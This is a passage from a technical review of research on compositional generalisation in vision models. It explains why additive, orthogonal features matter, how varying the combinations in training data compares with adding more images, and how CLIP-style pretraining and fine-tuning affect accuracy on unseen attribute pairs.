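- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any valid set of combinations are correct on all combinations.
- **Stability:** training on a different valid set does not change the predicted probabilities.

For $k$ attributes, the valid sets are either all sets of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, which is just over half, or certain sets of $k+1$. Each of these smaller sets has one starting combination and $k$ others that differ from it in a single attribute. If the classifiers learn by gradient descent on the usual logistic loss, the features $z_c$ of combination $c$ must satisfy

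$$z_c=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_{i,c_i},\qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\perp(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0})\ \text{ for } i\neq j.$$

Changing one attribute thus always adds the same vector, and the vectors for different attributes are at right angles. With two attributes, the four combinations form a rectangle. For bird type and background, the argument runs as follows:

1. When a linear classifier can separate the training points, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest possible gap between the two classes.
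2. Each valid set contains three of the four groups, so one type of bird occurs in only one group. That group must lie on the edge of the gap. Every group is in this position for some training set, and stability keeps the classifier the same, so all four lie on an edge.
3. The classifier's score for bird type is therefore the same on both backgrounds. Comparing the four training sets also shows that changing the bird adds the same vector on either background.
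4. This vector points straight across the gap, while changing the background moves a point along its edge. The two directions are therefore at right angles.

An additive structure without right angles can fail. Suppose the features are:

| | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | (0, 0) | (1.5, 1) |
| Waterbird | (2, 0) | (3.5, 1) |

Changing a landbird to a waterbird always adds $(2,0)$, and changing the background from water to land always adds $(1.5,1)$. If landbirds on land are missing from training, the widest gap between the classes lies between landbirds on water at $(0,0)$ and waterbirds on water at $(2,0)$, which puts the boundary where the first coordinate is 1. Landbirds on land have a first coordinate of 1.5, so the classifier misclassifies them as waterbirds. If waterbirds on land are missing instead, it classifies all four groups correctly.

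The features in this example do not form a rectangle, but they would still pass a test that withheld only waterbirds on land. A model can therefore generalise from its own training set without meeting the requirement in the paper's title, which applies to models that generalise from every valid training set. The paper describes exact stability as an idealisation. It also notes that the theory assumes only the classifiers are retrained, whereas in practice the encoder also depends on which combinations it was trained on.

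Another result is that the features need at least one dimension per attribute for linear classifiers to classify every combination, however many values each attribute has. For example, with two attributes of 20 values each, all 400 combinations can fit on the surface of an ordinary sphere.

The paper then measures how close pretrained models come to the ideal structure, testing the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, including DINOv3, on images with known attributes. It estimates the vector for each attribute value by averaging the features of all images with that value. Sums of these vectors explained about 40–60% of the variation in the relevant part of the features, compared with 12–42% for a randomly initialised network. Changes in different attributes had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 (zero means a right angle), compared with 0.32 for the random network.

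Models with a more additive structure were more accurate on unseen combinations when the classifiers were trained on 10% of all combinations. This correlation also held at other training percentages. It doesn't show that the additive structure caused the higher accuracy, because better pretraining could improve both.

### More images or more combinations

The same researchers, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, had earlier studied what kind of training data produces this structure. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), they trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to recognise two attributes with $n$ values each. Each value occurred in $k$ training combinations, so each network saw $nk$ of the $n^2$ possible pairs. To measure each network at its best, they kept the version that did best on the test combinations.

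With three values per attribute and two training combinations per value, the networks were nearly perfect on seen pairs but often failed on new ones. Accuracy on handwritten digits was about 78% lower in new colours than in familiar ones. One attribute in each dataset was usually much easier to recombine than the other.

With four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy on unseen pairs was still 60–80% lower than on seen ones. This experiment used $k=1$, so each value appeared with only one value of the other attribute, like the yellow apples and green bananas. The result therefore shows that more images cannot replace missing combinations, but it does not show whether more images help when there are enough combinations.

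Increasing the number of combinations did help, even with the number of images fixed. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy when reading attributes from the features | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Structure of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Below 80% | Near chance | Mixed |
| 25–75% | 100% | 60–80% | Partly additive |
| Above 75% | 100% | Above 90% on most datasets | Strongly additive and nearly orthogonal |

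For the second column, the researchers trained new linear classifiers on features from all combinations, including those withheld from the network. In the middle phase, the features contained full information about both attributes, but the network's own classifiers still made mistakes on new pairs. Being able to read an attribute from the features is therefore not enough for compositional generalisation.

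In theory, additive features make it possible to generalise from a much smaller share of combinations than the last phase required. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the features are exactly additive and their vectors are sufficiently independent, two training combinations per value are enough to classify every pair. As with additive functions, the combinations must link all the values in one connected graph. With 100 values per attribute, two combinations per value make 200 pairs, or 2% of the total. The networks trained from scratch needed far more because they first had to learn the additive structure.

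### What pretraining adds

A pretrained network may already have learned this structure from other images, but the type of pretraining matters. Camposampiero and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, generally did worse than the same networks trained from scratch. For ResNet-101 at $c=1$, pretraining lowered accuracy from 34% to 8% on I-RAVEN and from 42% to 28% on MPI3D. On Cars3D it also lowered accuracy on seen combinations, from 93% to 67%, so the fine-tuning itself was probably part of the problem there.

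Uselis and colleagues instead kept the pretrained networks fixed and trained small classifiers on their features. All the pretrained networks did better than ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and the large CLIP and DINOv2 models did best. CLIP was strongest on colour, and DINOv2 on attributes such as shape and size. Even these models improved when the classifiers were trained on more combinations, so pretraining did not remove the need for varied data.

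Comparisons between published models cannot show which part of their training helped. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, therefore trained their own CLIP models on controlled mixtures of images. The base was a collection of mostly natural photographs, to which they added drawings and other styles from DomainNet. One test used sketches of classes that the model had seen in photographs but never as sketches. The table shows the percentage classified correctly:

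| Sketches in training | Without other styles | With four other styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Other classes on the list of possible answers | 19.2 | 28.1 |
| Only classes not on that list | 27.1 | 36.9 |
| The test classes too | – | 44.3 |

Adding other styles, such as paintings and clip art, raised accuracy by 9 to 11 points. Adding sketches of other classes did not help if those classes were also possible answers. The task in the first row is domain generalisation, because the model has never seen a sketch. The second row tests compositional generalisation and should be easier, but accuracy was slightly lower.

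Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut, assuming that any sketch must belong to one of the classes already seen as sketches. Standard training similarly gives zero probability to a missing group. Using sketches of classes that were not possible answers removed the shortcut and raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points. Those sketches came from a different dataset, so their variety may also have contributed. On clip art, seeing some classes in the test style made almost no difference (27.6% against 27.4%), so compositional generalisation is not always the harder task.

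Generalisation failed almost completely for Quickdraw, a set of very simple line drawings. Even with all the other styles in training, the model recognised 51% of drawings from classes it had seen in this style and 2% from the other classes. Captions that never mentioned the style made the final features of Quickdraw images more similar to those of other images, but accuracy on those other classes fell to 0.7%. The network still processed the drawings differently in its earlier layers. Aligning the final features of training images was therefore not enough for generalisation, a concern Wang and colleagues also raise about CFA.

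The number of training images per object also matters. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models pretrained on public datasets of 3 million to 400 million images. The models had to find the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph, in test examples whose objects had each occurred in pretraining but never all together.

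For each example, they took the geometric mean of how often its $n$ objects occurred in pretraining:

$$f_{\text{avg}}=\big(f(o_1)\,f(o_2)\cdots f(o_n)\big)^{1/n}.$$

The models found the right match more often when this number was higher, across all the architectures and datasets tested. When searching for photographs, they did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, but in the other direction they did slightly worse on new combinations.

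The geometric mean makes rare objects especially important. If one object occurs a million times and another 100 times, the mean is 10,000. Adding 100 images of the rare object raises the mean as much as adding a million images of the common one. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore recommend balancing how often objects occur in the pretraining data, though they did not train models on balanced data to test this.

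This result is consistent with the need for varied combinations, because web images show a common object alongside many others, so more images of it usually mean more combinations. The retrieval task is also easier than naming every attribute. A model counts as correct if the right answer is among its first ten, and it can often succeed by recognising the objects without identifying how they relate.

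### When a combination counts as unseen

It is hard to know whether a combination is really new to a model trained on web images. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object as present in a training example only if the caption named it and an automatic tagger found it in the image. A photograph captioned "my new bicycle" with a dog in the background would therefore not count as an example of the pair "dog and bicycle". This rule classified 89–98% of the examples for caption retrieval as new combinations, mainly because captions often leave out background objects. An example with five objects also counts as new even if four of them often occur together.

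Removing similar images before training gives stronger evidence. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed near-duplicates of a set of test sketches from about 200 million web images. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images did only slightly worse on those sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest compositional generalisation as a reason, since the data still contained other sketches and other pictures of the same objects, but they do not rule out other causes.

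Many studies withhold combinations only from fine-tuning. Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned three pretrained models on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. CLIP and ViLT are models that match images with text. Diffusion Classifier uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to judge which description fits a picture best. In pictures of a single object, the models correctly named the following percentages of colour-shape pairs:

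| Model | Pairs in fine-tuning | Withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.6 | 91.2 |
| ViLT | 94.7 | 77.2 |
| Diffusion Classifier | 97.2 | 99.5 |

CLIP already scored 87.4% on the withheld pairs before fine-tuning, higher than its 80.6% on the other pairs. The web almost certainly contains pictures of red cubes, so high accuracy on these pairs is weak evidence that CLIP can generalise to new combinations.

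Results on harder tasks were less consistent. When a picture contained two objects and the models chose between three descriptions with withheld pairs, ViLT scored 99%, CLIP 80% and Diffusion Classifier 73%. All three had trouble with spatial relations when the choices included familiar descriptions, and they could not reliably tell left from right. Pearson and colleagues found that CLIP represented "left of" and "right of" almost identically. A model that ignores word order cannot tell "cube left of sphere" from "sphere left of cube", even if it recognises both objects.

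These models are much smaller than the latest commercial systems. With the commercial systems, as in the *COGITAO* tests of Gemini 3 Pro, researchers can control only which combinations appear in the prompt.
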